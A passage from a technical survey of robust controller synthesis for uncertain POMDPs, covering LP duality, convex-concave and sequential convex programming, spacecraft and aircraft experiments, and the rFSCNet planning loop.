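| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 6.6 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 5.8 |

The minimum is 5.8, the same value the greedy rule gives. With other successor values, another corner could be the worst, so the optimisation problem must include all four corners.

The corners describe the admissible distributions exactly. Suilen and colleagues contrast this with writing the lower and upper bounds directly into existing mixed-integer methods for POMDPs, which would let nature pick "distributions" that sum to more or less than one. In the example, nature could give every successor its lower bound, leaving 0.3 of the probability unassigned and lowering the average to 5.4.

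The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors, and 20 successors can give 184,756 corners. If a state offers several actions with uncertain outcomes, the constraint also has to hold for every combination of their corners, unless each action's worst case gets its own variable. Three actions with four corners each give 64 combinations. Suilen and colleagues expect this to be manageable because states in typical benchmarks have few successors. The widths of the intervals do not affect the problem's size, since a wide interval has no more endpoints than a narrow one.

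### Turning nature's minimum into a maximum

Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid enumerating the corners by using linear-programming duality, which turns a minimisation problem into a maximisation with the same optimal value. For successor values rᵢ and intervals [aᵢ, bᵢ], nature minimises Σ pᵢrᵢ subject to aᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ bᵢ and Σ pᵢ = 1.

Only the last condition links the different pᵢ. We can drop it and instead add λ · (1 − Σ pᵢ) to the objective, for some number λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the threshold of a specification.) The added term is zero for every true distribution. After rearranging, nature minimises

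λ + Σ pᵢ · (rᵢ − λ),

and it can now choose each pᵢ separately. If rᵢ is above λ, the best choice is the lower bound aᵢ, and if rᵢ is below λ, it is the upper bound bᵢ. The minimum is therefore

D(λ) = λ + Σ aᵢ · max(rᵢ − λ, 0) − Σ bᵢ · max(λ − rᵢ, 0).

D(λ) never exceeds the true worst case, because nature has more options without the condition than with it. For the right λ, the two are equal. The greedy rule gives the lowest-valued successors their upper bounds and the highest-valued ones their lower bounds, with at most one successor in between. If λ is the value of that successor, the greedy distribution also minimises the problem without the condition. Therefore

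worst case = max over λ of D(λ).

In the example, the successor in between has value 4, and

D(4) = 4 + 0.5 · 6 − 0.3 · 4 = 5.8.

Other choices of λ give a smaller D. D(0) is 5.4, the average that nature could reach if it left some probability unassigned, and D(10) is 4.6. D is linear between consecutive successor values, so its maximum always lies at one of them.

To write D(λ) with linear constraints, we add two non-negative variables for each successor, uᵢ for the amount by which rᵢ exceeds λ and vᵢ for the amount by which it falls short:

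V ≤ λ + Σ (aᵢuᵢ − bᵢvᵢ)
λ + uᵢ − vᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every i.

Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, prove that V is at most the worst case exactly when some λ, uᵢ and vᵢ satisfy these constraints. The constraints are linear even though the values rᵢ are also unknown, because only the known bounds aᵢ and bᵢ multiply a variable.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum makes the problem finite. The original constraint must hold for every P, whereas the new constraints need to hold only for some λ, which the solver can search for along with the policy. A poor choice of λ gives a bound that is lower than necessary but still valid.

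When the specification sets an upper limit, for example on expected cost, nature maximises, and the formula becomes the minimum over λ of λ + Σ bᵢ · max(rᵢ − λ, 0) − Σ aᵢ · max(λ − rᵢ, 0). In the example, λ = 4 gives 4 + 0.8 · 6 − 0.1 · 4 = 8.4, which is the average at the best corner for nature.

Cubuktepe and colleagues use a general matrix form that covers any polytope. They write the conditions on the probabilities as Cp + g ≥ 0, with a vector μ containing one non-negative multiplier for each row. With r for the vector of successor values, their constraint is V ≤ R + μᵀg with Cᵀμ + r = 0. This has the wrong sign for a worst case, because it corresponds to nature maximising the value. If some interval has positive width, μᵀg can be arbitrarily large, so the constraint does not limit V at all. The worst case needs V ≤ R − μᵀg with Cᵀμ = r. The error does not affect the policies that their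 algorithm certifies, because the algorithm checks each one with a separate robust verification.

### Comparing the sizes

For n successors, the dual adds 2n + 1 variables and n + 1 inequalities, not counting the sign conditions on uᵢ and vᵢ. With 20 successors, it adds 41 variables and 21 inequalities, while enumeration needs 184,756 inequalities. With the three successors of the example, the dual adds seven variables and four inequalities, while enumeration needs four inequalities and no new variables. Duality therefore helps only when states have many successors.

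Huynh and colleagues tested both versions on fully observable interval MDPs, looking for the largest set of actions such that every policy using only these actions robustly satisfies the specification. The two versions found equally large sets on every model, but the versions differed greatly in size and running time.

| Model | States | Inequalities, corners | Time, corners | Inequalities, dual | Time, dual |
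|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, fewest successors | 328 | 110,398 | 4.3 s | 31,010 | 7.7 s |
| Aircraft, medium | 453 | 585,749 | 22.7 s | 41,507 | 5.6 s |
| Aircraft, most successors | 640 | 2,814,507 | 145.4 s | 60,163 | 4.3 s |
| Vehicle navigation, largest | 567 | 2,858 | 2,565 s | 22,071 | 4,030 s |
| Obstacle course, largest | 113,036 | 226,724 | 3.2 s | 1,132,840 | 14.8 s |

In the aircraft models, the number of corners grows so quickly that a model with only 640 states needs nearly three million inequalities. In the other two models, states have few successors, and enumeration is faster. The sizes should carry over to uncertain POMDPs, because the constraint on each uncertain distribution is the same. The times may not carry over, since these problems contain yes-or-no decisions about actions instead of bilinear terms.

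### Separating choices from chance

In the two-door constraints, the uncertain accuracy appears only in the waiting state, where the robot has no choice to make, and the policy probabilities appear only where outcomes are deterministic. In most models, uncertain probabilities and policy probabilities appear together. If an agent chooses between two actions that both have uncertain outcomes, the products σ(s, a) · V(s′) appear in nature's problem. Duality still holds for each fixed policy, but each dual constraint has σ(s, a) · rᵢ on its right-hand side instead of rᵢ, so every uncertain transition adds a nonconvex constraint.

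Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore first convert the model into a simple uncertain POMDP. In such a model, every state has at most two actions, and if it has two, each leads to one particular successor with certainty. States with a choice have no randomness, and states with uncertain outcomes have no choice. The conversion, which Junges and colleagues introduced for ordinary POMDPs, has two parts:

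1. Split larger choices into a series of choices between two options. The robot first decides whether to look or to open a door, and if it opens one, it decides which. If it looks with probability 0.5 and opens the left door with 0.3 and the right with 0.2, the second decision is left with probability 0.6. The new states need new observations, and states that looked alike before must get the same new ones.
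2. After each choice, add a separate state for each action. The action leads there with certainty, and the original random outcome follows from there.

A state with m actions becomes m − 1 choice states and m outcome states, so the model grows only linearly, and the optimal expected reward stays the same. The uncertain constraint in an outcome state is then

V(s) ≤ R(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · V(s′) for every admissible P,

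with no policy variable in it. For constraints of this kind, linear-programming duality gives an exact replacement that is itself linear. The only nonconvex constraints left are those in the choice states, which have the form

V(s) ≤ σ · V(s₁) + (1 − σ) · V(s₂),

plus any immediate reward. These contain no uncertain number, so the number of bilinear terms doesn't depend on how many successors the random outcomes have.

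The memory has to be added to the model before this conversion because, as Junges and colleagues point out, the conversion preserves only what memoryless policies can do. Otherwise, a controller with several nodes could use the extra states to change nodes in the middle of a decision, which the original controller can't do.

### What the assumptions cost

The formulation needs positive lower bounds on the transition probabilities, because without them it can certify a false bound. For example, the robot may climb a kerb with a success probability q per attempt anywhere in [0, 0.5]. A lower bound x on its probability of eventually succeeding must satisfy x ≤ q + (1 − q)·x for every such q. Setting x = 1 satisfies this, since q = 0 only requires x ≤ x, but the true worst case is zero because the robot never succeeds when q = 0. Since such intervals are excluded, the modeller must decide whether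 a rare event is possible at all.

Zero probabilities in the policy cause the same error. If the two-door robot never opens a door, then p_L = p_R = 0 and the constraints allow x = c = w = 1, although the robot never succeeds. Both groups therefore require every action to have a positive probability. For strict thresholds, this requirement does not, in principle, affect whether a suitable controller exists. Junges and colleagues prove, for known probabilities, that if some k-node controller reaches its goal while avoiding bad states with a probability above the threshold, then so does some k-node controller that gives every action a positive probability. The same holds for closed intervals that meet the condition on lower bounds, because the controller beats the threshold within the same finite number of steps for all admissible models, and it still does so after a small enough change to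 its action probabilities.

The requirement can matter when the threshold equals the best achievable value. The one-look controller guarantees 0.7, but only 0.696 if it must open the other door one time in a hundred.

Very small probabilities are also a numerical risk. If p_L = p_R = 10⁻⁶ and the solver tolerates constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶, it can report x = 1 although the true worst case is 0.7. An implementation needs a lower limit on the policy probabilities well above the solver's tolerance, and an independent check of the final policy.

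The engineer also has to choose the number of memory nodes in advance, and extra nodes make the optimisation problem much larger. A model with 1,000 states, three actions per state and five successors per action has 15,000 transitions. If the optimisation also chooses the memory updates, four nodes give 4,000 states with twelve actions each, and so 240,000 transitions. Fixing the updates in advance reduces this to 60,000, but the optimisation can then only find controllers that use those updates.

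Finally, both methods assume a rectangular uncertainty set in which the admissible distributions for each state and action form a convex polytope. Requiring convexity does not change the worst case here. For example, if one expert puts an accuracy at 0.7 and another at 0.9, also allowing every value in between adds no new extreme points. Sets with curved boundaries, such as all distributions within a certain Euclidean distance of an estimate, can have infinitely many extreme points, so enumeration fails, and their dual constraints are generally no longer linear. An engineer can enclose such a set in a polytope and keep a valid guarantee, but nature can then choose some distributions that the original set excluded.

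## Solving the nonconvex problem by repeated convex approximation

Enumerating the corners or taking the dual makes the synthesis problem finite, but it still contains products of a policy probability and a value. Both groups approximate these products. They start from some policy, replace each product with a simpler expression that is accurate near that policy, solve the simpler problem, and repeat around the new policy. Suilen and colleagues' approximation never overstates the guarantee. Cubuktepe and colleagues' approximation is closer and takes less computation, but it can overstate the guarantee, so they have to check every policy it produces.

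### Approximating from the safe side

Write σ for the probability of an action and r for the value of the state it leads to. The constraint V ≤ σr is nonconvex. Suilen and colleagues apply the convex-concave procedure, a general method for constraints that split into a convex and a concave part. The product splits as follows:

−σr = ½(σ − r)² − ½(σ² + r²).

The first term on the right is convex and can stay. The second is concave and causes the difficulty, so they replace it with its tangent at the current point (σ̂, r̂). The tangent of a concave function never lies below the function, so the replacement can only make −σr look larger, and σr smaller, than it is. The approximation of σr works out as

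σr − ½[(σ − σ̂)² + (r − r̂)²].

The tangent is exact at the current point and elsewhere underestimates the true value by half the squared distance from that point. Any solution of the approximate problem therefore satisfies the original constraints, and its value in the starting state is a valid guarantee. For an expected cost that must stay below a limit, the signs reverse and the tangent overestimates the cost.

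The tangent printed in the paper has a sign error in its first term. With σ̂ = 0.5 and r̂ = 10, this would add 100.25 to the estimate's error. The result would still be safe, but even the current policy would violate its own constraints, so the sign error is presumably a misprint.

The size of the shortfall depends on the units of the reward. If σ moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and r from 10 to 12, the approximation is 2.005 too low. With rewards measured in tens, r moves from 1 to 1.2 and the shortfall is 0.025, or 0.25 in the original units. Probabilities of reaching a target don't have this problem because they always lie between zero and one.

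Because the approximation is cautious, it may have no solution near the current policy even if the original problem has one. Suilen and colleagues therefore add a penalty variable to each approximated constraint. A positive penalty relaxes the constraint, and the objective charges τ for each unit of penalty. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting policy and values for the states.
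2. Build the convex approximation around them and solve it.
3. Compute the exact worst case of the resulting policy with robust value iteration, and stop if it meets the specification.
4. Otherwise, take this policy and its exact values as the new current point, raise τ by a fixed amount up to a maximum, and return to step 2.

If all penalties are zero, the policy meets the specification, so the check in step 3 is not needed for soundness. The check saves time because a policy can meet the specification while some penalties are still positive. Suilen and colleagues added it after finding that the standard rule of stopping only when the penalties reach zero greatly increased the running time.

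The two-door robot shows the effect. Suppose the threshold is 0.68, the controller is memoryless and the robot has to look at least once. After each reading, the robot opens the indicated door, opens the other door or looks again, each with probability 1/3 in the starting policy. That policy succeeds half the time. If we approximate only the products of two unknowns, the first convex problem can guarantee at most 0.677, which is below the threshold, so some penalty stays positive. The policy it produces opens the indicated door with probability 0.69, looks again with probability 0.31 and almost never opens the other door. With a lower limit of 0.001 on the probability of opening the other door, the policy's true worst-case success probability is 0.699, so it passes the check after one round.

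### How many rounds it takes

Suilen and colleagues tested the procedure on four kinds of problem, each in three versions: with exact probabilities, a narrow interval and a wide interval. In the grid and the maze, a robot must reach a target although its moves sometimes go wrong. In the aircraft model, a pilot must avoid an intruder using imperfect readings of its altitude and vertical speed. In the network model, a scheduler sends wireless traffic without seeing the state of each user's channel. All the policies are memoryless. The table gives the number of rounds and the time the Gurobi solver needed, with a one-hour limit.

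| Problem and requirement | States | Exact probabilities | Narrow interval | Wide interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, cost at most 25 | 30 | 49 rounds, 1.4 s | 104 rounds, 4.7 s | 2,122 rounds, 106 s |
| Grid, probability at least 0.92 | 18 | 8 rounds, 0.1 s | 9 rounds, 0.2 s | 56 rounds, 6 s |
| Aircraft, at least 0.80 | 175,861 | 2 rounds, 6 s | 5 rounds, 40 s | 13 rounds, 107 s |
| Aircraft, at least 0.93 | 175,861 | 22 rounds, 137 s | 67 rounds, 637 s | 143 rounds, 1,314 s |
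| Aircraft, at least 0.95 | 175,861 | 40 rounds, 274 s | 172 rounds, 1,476 s | time-out |
| Network, strictest limit | 38,719 | 12 rounds, 135 s | 12 rounds, 172 s | 12 rounds, 336 s |

Problems with wide intervals take longer to solve because they need more rounds and, in the network model, because each round is numerically harder. The number of states is a poor predictor of the number of rounds. The maze has 30 states but took 2,122 rounds because Suilen and colleagues set its threshold close to the point where the procedure stops finding solutions.

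### A closer approximation that can be too optimistic

Cubuktepe and colleagues use sequential convex programming, which replaces the whole product with a linear expression. Multiplying out gives

σr = σ̂r + r̂σ − σ̂r̂ + (σ − σ̂)(r − r̂).

The last term is the product of two changes, so it is small near the current point, and the linearisation drops it. Around σ̂ = 0.5 and r̂ = 10, this leaves 0.5r + 10σ − 5.

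| σ and r | True product | Linear approximation | Convex-concave approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 and 12 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.195 |
| 0.6 and 8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.795 |

The linear approximation is off by only 0.2 in both cases, a tenth of the convex-concave error. The approximation is too low if the probability and the value move in the same direction, and too high if they move in opposite directions. In the last row, the constraint V ≤ σr would let the solver set V to 5.0 although the policy's true value is only 4.8. A solution of the linearised problem may therefore have zero penalties and still miss the threshold.

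In exchange, every constraint is linear. Dualisation already gives linear constraints for the uncertain transitions, so each round solves a linear programme instead of a problem with quadratic constraints.

The linearised constraint in the paper has an extra factor of σ, because it multiplies σ by a bracket that includes the linearised product, which already contains σ. For two actions that each have probability 0.5 and lead to a state with value 10, the printed formula gives 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 5 = 5 instead of 10. The printed formula is also quadratic in σ, so the problem would not be a linear programme. The 2021 version by Cubuktepe and colleagues has the same formula. The correct constraint adds the linearised products without multiplying them by σ again, and the implementation presumably did this.

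### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are the uncertain POMDP, the threshold and a starting policy, which in the experiments gives every action the same probability. The algorithm also keeps the best worst-case value found so far, which starts at zero, and a number δ, which starts at 1.5 and limits how far the next policy may move. The limits for each policy probability are

σ̂/(1 + δ) ≤ σ ≤ σ̂(1 + δ),

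and the values of the states have the same kind of limits. This is the trust region, the neighbourhood in which the algorithm relies on the linear approximation. As long as δ exceeds 10⁻⁴, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Fix the current candidate policy and run robust verification on the resulting interval Markov chain. This gives the exact worst-case value of every state, including the starting state.
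2. If the value of the starting state exceeds the threshold, return the policy.
3. Otherwise, compare this value with the best one so far. If it is higher, accept the candidate. Its probabilities and exact values become the new σ̂ and r̂, and δ grows by a factor of 1.5.
4. If it is not higher, reject the candidate, keep the old σ̂ and r̂, and divide δ by 1.5.
5. Linearise around σ̂ and r̂, solve the linear programme and take its policy as the next candidate.

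The linear programme maximises the value of the starting state minus 10,000 times the sum of the penalties. One penalty relaxes the threshold, which is often out of reach within the trust region. The linear programme would then have no solution without this penalty. The other penalties relax the linearised constraints. The threshold penalty alone is enough to make the linear programme solvable, because the old policy, with the exact values from its verification, satisfies all the linearised constraints.

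Because σ and r can differ from σ̂ and r̂ by at most a factor of 1 + δ, the error of the linear approximation is at most δ²σ̂r̂. With σ̂ = 0.5, r̂ = 10 and δ = 0.2, σ stays between 0.417 and 0.6 and r between 8.33 and 12, so the error is at most 0.2. With δ = 1.5, this bound is more than twice the product σ̂r̂, so in the early rounds the algorithm relies on verification to catch mistakes. Each rejection shrinks δ, and the error shrinks faster than the step, so eventually either the algorithm finds an improvement or the current policy is one that no small step improves. The trust region also keeps every action's probability above zero, as the formulation requires.

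The printed algorithm has two small errors. It compares the verified value with λ, although the input list uses κ for the threshold. If δ falls below its limit, the algorithm also returns the last solution of the linear programme without verifying it. It is better to use the last accepted policy, because its worst case is known.

With the two doors, the threshold of 0.68 and the same starting policy, the run takes two linear programmes if we leave the three-way choice as it is.

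| Policy | Open indicated door | Open other door | Look again | Predicted value | Verified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – | 0.500 |
| After round 1 | 0.795 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.708 | 0.654 |
| After round 2 | 0.953 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.694 | 0.690 |

The algorithm verifies the starting policy first and accepts it, because 0.5 is more than zero. Accepting it raises δ to 2.25, so in the first linear programme each probability can fall to 0.333/3.25 = 0.103. The programme lowers the probability of looking again while raising the value of doing so, and because these changes have opposite signs, the prediction is too high. It exceeds 0.7, the most that any memoryless controller can guarantee. Without verification, the algorithm would have returned a policy that misses the threshold. The verified value of 0.654 is still an improvement, so the algorithm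 accepts the candidate and continues from there. In the second round the policy changes less, the prediction is nearly right, and the policy passes verification.

The convex-concave procedure needed only one round here, but each of its problems has quadratic constraints, which matters more as the model grows.

### The spacecraft

In experiments published in 2021, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested the algorithm on a spacecraft that orbits the earth along one of 36 predefined trajectories. Following a trajectory uses no fuel. To avoid other objects in space, the spacecraft can switch to a trajectory within 250 km of its position, but the switch may fail and put it on an unintended nearby trajectory.

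The model divides each trajectory into 200 or 600 points. The spacecraft observes its position only as one of 40 locations per trajectory, so each observation covers five neighbouring points in the coarse model and 15 in the fine one. There are 1,440 observations in all. The probabilities of reaching the intended trajectory and of locating other objects correctly both lie in [0.50, 0.95]. The policy should maximise the probability of completing an orbit without a close encounter.

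| Model | Points per trajectory | Memory nodes | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 200 | 1 | 36,048 | 65,263 |
| S2 | 200 | 5 | 349,480 | 698,960 |
| S3 | 600 | 1 | 108,000 | 195,573 |
| S4 | 600 | 2 | 342,750 | 665,073 |

Five memory nodes make the model almost ten times as large. The paper does not explain the extra factor of two, which probably comes from splitting the larger choices into two-way ones.

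After 20 minutes of computation, the policies with memory were better than those without, and a finer resolution also gave a higher probability of success. Only the memory comparison is between policies for the same model. The resolution comparison is between different models, because S1 and S3 divide the trajectories differently and so describe the spacecraft's surroundings with different precision. The smaller models reached their final value sooner because each round took less time.

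In the runs that Cubuktepe and colleagues show, the spacecraft switched trajectories 17 times with one memory node and four times with five. Adding the nodes also cut the average length of its path from 375 to 188. Remembering earlier observations can help the spacecraft narrow down where it is, so it probably has less need to switch as a precaution.

To measure the value of robustness, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the algorithm on the four models with nominal probabilities until it reached the best value, then computed the worst-case performance of the resulting policies under the intervals. All four policies failed the requirement, and the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. Robust synthesis took roughly ten times as long as nominal synthesis. The 60-point increase is a worst case, and it would be much smaller if the true probabilities were close to the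 nominal ones. The intervals are also wide, since they include switches that work anywhere from half the time to 95% of the time.

In another version, the spacecraft has to complete its orbit at the lowest expected cost. Each switch has a cost based on its fuel use, and a close encounter costs 10,000 newton-seconds, far more than any switch. Cubuktepe and colleagues narrowed the intervals to [0.90, 0.95] for this version. The policy for S1 had a worst-case cost of 178 newton-seconds, and the five-node policy for S2 had a cost of 153, which is 14% less. Since one encounter costs 10,000, the expected number of encounters under the S1 policy is below 0.018 in every admissible model.

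The robust verification step had numerical problems on S3 and S4, the two fine-grained models, so there are no cost results for them. The guarantee depends entirely on this step. When it fails, the linear programme may still produce a policy, but the policy's worst case is unknown.

### The aircraft

The 2021 aircraft model is larger than that of Suilen and colleagues and differs in its details. The state consists of the own aircraft's position and speed relative to an intruder, divided into 900 position cells and 100 speed cells. Each time step lasts one second. The own aircraft chooses how to accelerate in two dimensions, but its pilot responds with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. The aircraft observes the intruder's position only to within 300 feet. It must reach the target while keeping a distance of 400 feet in either direction. The model has 476,009 states and 866,889 transitions.

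The intruder accelerates at random, and the probability that it accelerates in a particular direction is uncertain. Cubuktepe and colleagues used three ranges for this probability: [0.2, 0.8] for intruder A1, [0.3, 0.7] for A2 and [0.4, 0.6] for A3. They computed a policy for each within minutes and report success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, respectively.

This order is very unlikely to be right. The range [0.2, 0.8] allows every model that [0.4, 0.6] allows, so a policy that guarantees 0.997 against A1 guarantees at least 0.997 against A3, where the paper reports only 0.76. The printed order is possible, because the algorithm can get stuck at a poor policy, but it is much more likely that 0.76 belongs to the widest range and 0.997 to the narrowest. The 2021 conference version has the same order as the preprint.

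Cubuktepe and colleagues then evaluated the policy for A3, the narrowest range, against A1, the widest, where it guaranteed only 0.55. A policy designed for A1 guarantees 0.76 there, 21 percentage points more. An engineer who makes the intervals too narrow therefore gets a guarantee that is correct for the model but much too high for the real intruder.

### Comparison with the earlier method

Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the convex-concave method on the same models, using a computer with 64 GB of memory. It ran out of memory on every spacecraft model except S1, where it had a small advantage over the new algorithm. The new algorithm's policies for S2, S3 and S4 were better than the policy the convex-concave method found for S1. The comparison with S2 is the fairest, because S2 describes the same spacecraft as S1 and only adds memory to the policy.

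In the aircraft example, the old method ran out of memory for all three intruders. To compare the methods, Cubuktepe and colleagues built two coarser models, A4 and A5, with 18,718 states each. The new method was faster on both, and its policy was slightly worse on A4 but better on A5.

When both methods fit into memory, neither is clearly better. The new algorithm's advantage is that it can handle larger models, which can describe the system in more detail and give the policy more memory. The experiments do not show how much of this advantage comes from dualisation and how much from replacing quadratic constraints with linear ones, because Cubuktepe and colleagues made both changes at once.

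### When a run fails

A run fails if the trust region shrinks below its limit, the convex-concave procedure settles at a point with positive penalties, or time runs out. Starting from δ = 1.5, 24 rejections in a row end the sequential algorithm. Suilen (2025) presents both methods in the doctoral thesis *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* and notes that they converge only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy may still be better.

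If the engineer raises the two-door threshold back to 0.75 and searches for a memoryless controller, the worst-case value climbs towards 0.7 and the run fails. This is the correct result, because no memoryless controller can guarantee more than 0.7.

Now suppose the engineer allows three memory nodes and lets the optimisation choose the memory updates. A three-node controller that waits for a lead of two guarantees 0.845, so the problem has a solution. But if the starting policy treats all nodes alike and picks the next node at random, the three nodes have the same value, and moving to one rather than another makes no difference to the linear programme. When the policy reaches the best memoryless behaviour, with a value of 0.7, the linear approximation predicts no gain from any change, including those that would lead to the better controller.

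Whether the run makes further progress depends on which of many equally good solutions the solver returns. The engineer can avoid this dependence by making the nodes slightly different at the start, or by fixing the memory updates in advance so that each node has its own meaning.

In both failures, the algorithm returns a policy with a worst case of about 0.7, so a user cannot tell them apart from the output. Both groups recommend rerunning the method from another starting policy when this happens. Cubuktepe and colleagues used only the uniform starting policy in their experiments, so their results do not show how much the outcome varies with the starting policy.

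More runs may find a better policy, but no number of failed runs proves that none exists. In the aircraft experiments of Suilen and colleagues, the method timed out with the wide interval and the threshold of 0.95, and it is unknown whether a memoryless policy could have met that threshold. Upper bounds such as those of Krale and colleagues can settle some of these cases.

A run may also fail because the verification can be too pessimistic for a sensor with constant accuracy. For such a sensor, an engineer can use parameter lifting to recheck a policy that narrowly misses the threshold before discarding it.

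A run can also fail because the controller has too few memory nodes. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) criticizes sequential convex programming for requiring the size and structure of the memory to be fixed beforehand, and proposes deriving the controller from a trained neural network instead.

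## Computing controllers by alternating with worst-case models

Sequential convex programming puts every admissible model into one optimisation problem. Another family of methods works on one model, or a few, at a time. They all follow roughly the same loop:

1. Verify the current controller and find an admissible model that hurts it as much as possible.
2. Improve the controller on that model, as if the model were exact.
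3. Go back to step 1 until time runs out, then return the controller with the best verified worst case.

Step 2 can use any planner for ordinary POMDPs, or a neural network, because the guarantee comes only from the verification in step 1.

### When the loop runs in circles

Suppose the two-door robot's safe door is always on the left in one admissible model and always on the right in another, instead of being placed by a coin toss. The sensor's accuracy is 0.7 in both models. If the loop starts with a controller that opens the left door at once, the second model is the worst for it. The best controller for that model opens the right door at once, which makes the first model the worst. The best controller for the first model opens the left door at once, so the loop repeats.

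Both controllers have a worst case of 0. Looking once and opening the indicated door would guarantee 0.7, but the loop never produces that controller. It overfits each controller to the latest model, and looking is pointless when the robot plans for only one model.

Small steps avoid the circle. Let the robot choose at random between opening left, opening right and looking first, and let each round shift only a little probability towards whatever helps in the current worst model. With a step size of 0.3, the first two rounds look like this:

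| Controller | Open left | Open right | Look first | Success, left door safe | Success, right door safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| After a step on the "left" model | 0.463 | 0.163 | 0.373 | 0.725 | 0.425 |
| After a step on the "right" model | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.413 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The steps on the two models largely cancel in their effect on the door probabilities, but both raise the probability of looking. If the steps shrink over time, the controller approaches the one that always looks first. Progress is not steady, since the first step lowers the worst case from 0.567 to 0.425, so the algorithm has to store the best controller it has verified.

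### Pessimistic iterative planning

A recurrent neural network reads observations one at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, its hidden state, as memory. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) use such a network for the controller in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*. They call the general loop pessimistic iterative planning and their version rFSCNet. rFSCNet handles interval models with positive lower bounds and minimises the worst-case expected cost of reaching a goal.

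The first model sets each probability to the midpoint of its interval, adjusted so that the probabilities sum to one. rFSCNet imitates a policy for this model. Computing an optimal policy is infeasible, so rFSCNet uses a fast approximation such as Q_MDP, which first solves the model as if the state were visible. This gives a cost Q(s, a) for every state and action. At belief b, the policy takes the action with the lowest average cost Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a).

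Q_MDP in effect assumes that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. If looking costs 1 and waiting costs 0.5, a Q_MDP robot in front of the two doors waits, because Q_MDP assumes the robot will know the safe door after either action. The robot therefore waits forever and never finds out which door is safe. rFSCNet can instead use the fast informed bound, which takes the next observation into account, but this made no major difference in the experiments.

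Next, rFSCNet simulates this policy on the current model in 256 runs of up to 200 steps and records every history with the action the policy chose. It trains the network to choose the same actions after the same histories. The network takes only observations as input, while the policy it imitates uses beliefs computed from the model.

The worst-case cost of the network itself cannot be computed, because its memory can take infinitely many values, so rFSCNet extracts a finite-state controller from it. It groups the hidden states into at most k clusters, for example with k-means++, and each cluster becomes a memory node. To fill in the controller's tables, it feeds the network the centre of each cluster together with each possible observation. The output gives the action probabilities, and the cluster of the new hidden state gives the next node. rFSCNet drops unreachable nodes.

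Robust value iteration then computes the controller's worst-case cost. In this calculation, nature may choose differently in every memory node, so the resulting worst case usually does not correspond to any single POMDP. The next round needs a single POMDP, though. rFSCNet finds one with a linear programme, which chooses one distribution T(s, a, ·) within the intervals for each state s and action a, so as to maximise

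Σₙ σ(a, n) · Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, n′).

Here V is the worst-case cost from the verification, σ(a, n) is the probability that the controller takes action a in node n, given the observation in state s, and n′ is the next node.

The verified worst-case probability that the majority controller's first two readings agree is 0.52, which requires two different sensor accuracies. The linear programme, with the signs reversed because nature now minimises the probability, allows only one accuracy. Its solution is 0.7, the accuracy of the worst fixed sensor.

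The programme won't always find the worst model, because the sum gives every memory node the same weight, however rarely a run reaches it. For the rover in front of large, angular sand grains, the worst-case error rates for the texture sensor are opposite at the nodes after "large" and "small", so their terms cancel, although the rover reaches the node after "large" at least 89% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues present the programme as a heuristic. A poor choice can waste a round, but it cannot make the guarantee wrong, because the verification does not use the chosen model.

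rFSCNet has only modest protection against overfitting. Its network keeps its weights between rounds, so it carries over what it learned on earlier models, but its training data come only from the current model. The loop would converge to a local optimum if every new controller had a better worst-case value than the last and every new model were truly the worst. A better value on the current model is not enough, since every controller in the circular example improves on its predecessor in that way. Training a network does not guarantee a better worst-case value, so rFSCNet runs for at most 50 rounds and returns the best controller it has verified.

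### How it compares with sequential convex programming

One test problem is an aircraft that must avoid an intruder, and the other three are grid worlds. In Avoid, the agent must keep away from patrols. In Evade, it must get past a faster adversary, and in Intercept, it must meet another robot before that robot leaves the grid. The uncertain probabilities lie in [0.6, 0.8] for the aircraft and in [0.1, 0.4] for the grids, where they are the chance that a move covers several cells. Every action has a cost of 1, and a crash or a bad state adds 100.

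| Problem | States | Worst-case cost if the agent saw the state | rFSCNet, median of 20 runs | rFSCNet, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.24 | 103.30 | 102.03 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.05 | 18.51 | 18.16 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.19 | 37.61 | 36.65 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 16.99 | 56.20 | 34.95 |

All controllers in the table have at most nine nodes. Sequential convex programming with three nodes reached 116.03 on Aircraft and 37.97 on Evade, so rFSCNet was clearly better on Aircraft and about equal on Evade. rFSCNet was also better on Avoid. Sequential convex programming with three nodes was better on Intercept, probably because this task depends on gathering information, which Q_MDP does badly.

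With nine nodes, sequential convex programming did worse than rFSCNet on all four problems. A nine-node controller can do everything a three-node one can, so the decline from three nodes to nine is due to the search. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that the extra variables lead the search to worse local optima. Changing the maximum controller size made little difference to rFSCNet.

The better controllers took longer to compute. On Aircraft, rFSCNet needed 10,563 seconds in its slowest configuration, compared with 1,134 seconds for sequential convex programming with three nodes. That is enough time to run the older method from nine different starting policies, which the comparison did not include.

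Galesloot and colleagues compared training the network on worst-case models with training it only on the model in the middle of the intervals, using the same planner and extraction method for both. Training on worst-case models gave a lower median cost on Intercept (79.71 against 110.47) and Aircraft (102.95 against 105.91), but a higher one on Avoid (20.19 against 18.83) and Evade (37.96 against 36.64). Ignoring the intervals may simply not hurt a planner's results on Evade. The other baselines, such as training on a new random model in every round, were erratic, and some did very badly on Avoid.

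### Policy gradients on a finite set of models

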